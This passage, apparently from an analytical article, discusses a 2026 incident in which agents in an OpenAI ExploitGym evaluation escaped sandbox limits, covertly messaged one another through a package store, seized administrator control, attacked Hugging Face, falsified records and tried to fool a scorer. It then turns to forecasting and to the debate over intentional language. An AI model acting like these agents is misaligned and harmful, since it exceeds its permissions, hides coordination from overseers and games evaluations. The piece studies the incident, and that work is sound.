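OpenAI made most of these findings in later searches, but plenty of evidence existed beforehand. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file left a note in the package store asking others to upload it. By late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, and the staff on call decided that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI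 discovered that someone had taken administrator control of the store. It closed the routes it knew about, switched to a fresh copy, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The statistician, who relies on past runs, could have used this record to predict that agents would again try to communicate and reach the internet. Even the target was partly predictable, since agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, though it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this at the time.

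The repairs of early July provide a natural test of goal ascription. They removed the old route for messages, so a forecaster who looked only at the mechanism would have expected the messages to stop. If the forecaster thought the agents wanted help with impossible tasks, the natural prediction was that they would look for another route, and they had a new message board within about 20 hours of the first runs. This favours the goal-based prediction, but not decisively. The main model had trained while the earlier board was in use, so a forecaster who knew its training could have predicted that the agents would start using a board again out of habit.

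Nobody is known to have made a forecast in advance from either the design or the agents' goals, and it is easy to overestimate how much such a forecast would have got right. The design made some kind of break-out likely, but nothing in it suggested that hundreds of agents would spend days studying an imaginary scorer. The goal and the false belief together explain that behaviour well, but METR identified them from the transcripts afterwards. A forecaster could in principle have read the ExploitGym paper in early July, asked what an agent with an impossible task would conclude from it, and predicted attempts to fool the scorer. Neither approach would have let anyone predict that 700 agents would attack a particular company on a particular weekend.

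The harness seems to matter more than the goal for how often such behaviour occurs. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt that its customers use in Codex. The agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure was less than 1% of what it was under the lighter prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The agents presumably still wanted to pass, so someone who knew only their goal would have missed a hundredfold difference. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which was responsible. It also doesn't show whether the prompt changed the agents' goal or only limited how they could pursue it.

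### The dispute over intentional language

The incident also started an argument about whether to describe AI systems in such terms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents a civilization. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) reports that he also nicknamed some of them after figures from ancient Macedonia and Rome.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues more modestly that intentional terms compress behaviour and yield testable counterfactuals. Here, "they wanted to find out how the scorer worked" connects projects that look unrelated in a list of commands, including the attack, the falsified records and the experiments at the end of a run. It also implies that telling the agents the true scoring rule would have changed what they did. This defence requires only that the description yield checkable predictions about cases that have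 not yet occurred; the agents need not resemble people.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) goes further and argues that treating agents as human-like predicts them much better than treating them as programs that repeat patterns in text. He points to agents that sacrificed themselves for the group, worked on things that brought them no immediate benefit, formed a hierarchy, and sometimes argued or refused. He argues that expecting human-like behaviour explains all of these, whereas seeing only a program requires a new theory for each. He compares this to saying that Amazon wants something, or that the chess program Stockfish is trying to protect its king.

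These comparisons support ascribing goals, but they don't support the stronger claim. Stockfish protects its king without being like a person. People sometimes do each of the things listed and sometimes don't, so a theory that accounts for both sacrifice and refusal has not predicted either. In some respects the agents were also quite unlike a human crowd. If 1,200 people could see that a crime was under way, one would expect somebody to report it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried, partly because they saw no easy way to do so.

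Comparing an agent to a human can also lead a forecaster to underestimate what the agent will do. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human words to predict behaviour, from strong anthropomorphism, which assumes that the system is human in every respect. The strong form would suggest that no agent would go to such lengths over a mere test, since no sensible person would. Cheung prefers the mathematician Timothy Gowers's use of "want", which describes outward behaviour that we can reasonably think of as fulfilling aims and makes no claim about feelings.

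Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the AI industry's language, objects that talk of minds misdescribes what happened. In *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Cybernetic Forests), the first of Salvaggio's essays on the incident, Salvaggio points out that "1,200 agents" mostly means one model run 1,200 times. Each run extends a text in ways that training has rewarded, and running the model many times gives it many chances to make the same mistake. Salvaggio thinks attributing a mind to all the runs together makes them seem scarier than they are and distorts our idea of what it means for such systems to coordinate.

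His point about copies is useful for prediction. If 1,200 independent experts had read the ExploitGym paper and agreed that they faced a strict scorer, their agreement would be good evidence that they did. Copies of one model that read the same paper are likely to make the same error, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. For the same reason, METR's 100 motives are far from 100 independent observations. METR also suggests that being copies helps explain how the agents understood one another's terse messages so easily. But even identical copies behaved differently. Some withdrew, some refused and some gave orders, and predicting which would do what requires looking at each one's task, remaining budget and beliefs.

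Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, grants that asking what a model is trying to do can be "a genuinely useful question". He objects to a radical version of the intentional stance that treats the model's goals as the only explanation worth having and leaves out that designers decided what to reward, which safeguards to remove and what the system could reach. He fears that this moves responsibility from the company to the machine. Goedecke replies that it need not, because if overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, we would still blame the company that employed them.

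The two pieces are closer on responsibility than their titles suggest, and neither needs to settle what a model is to forecast its behavior. Salvaggio's warning still matters in practice, because a company that explained the break-in only by what its agents wanted might try to train those wants out of them and leave the impossible tasks and the shared store in place, although these would have been much easier to fix.
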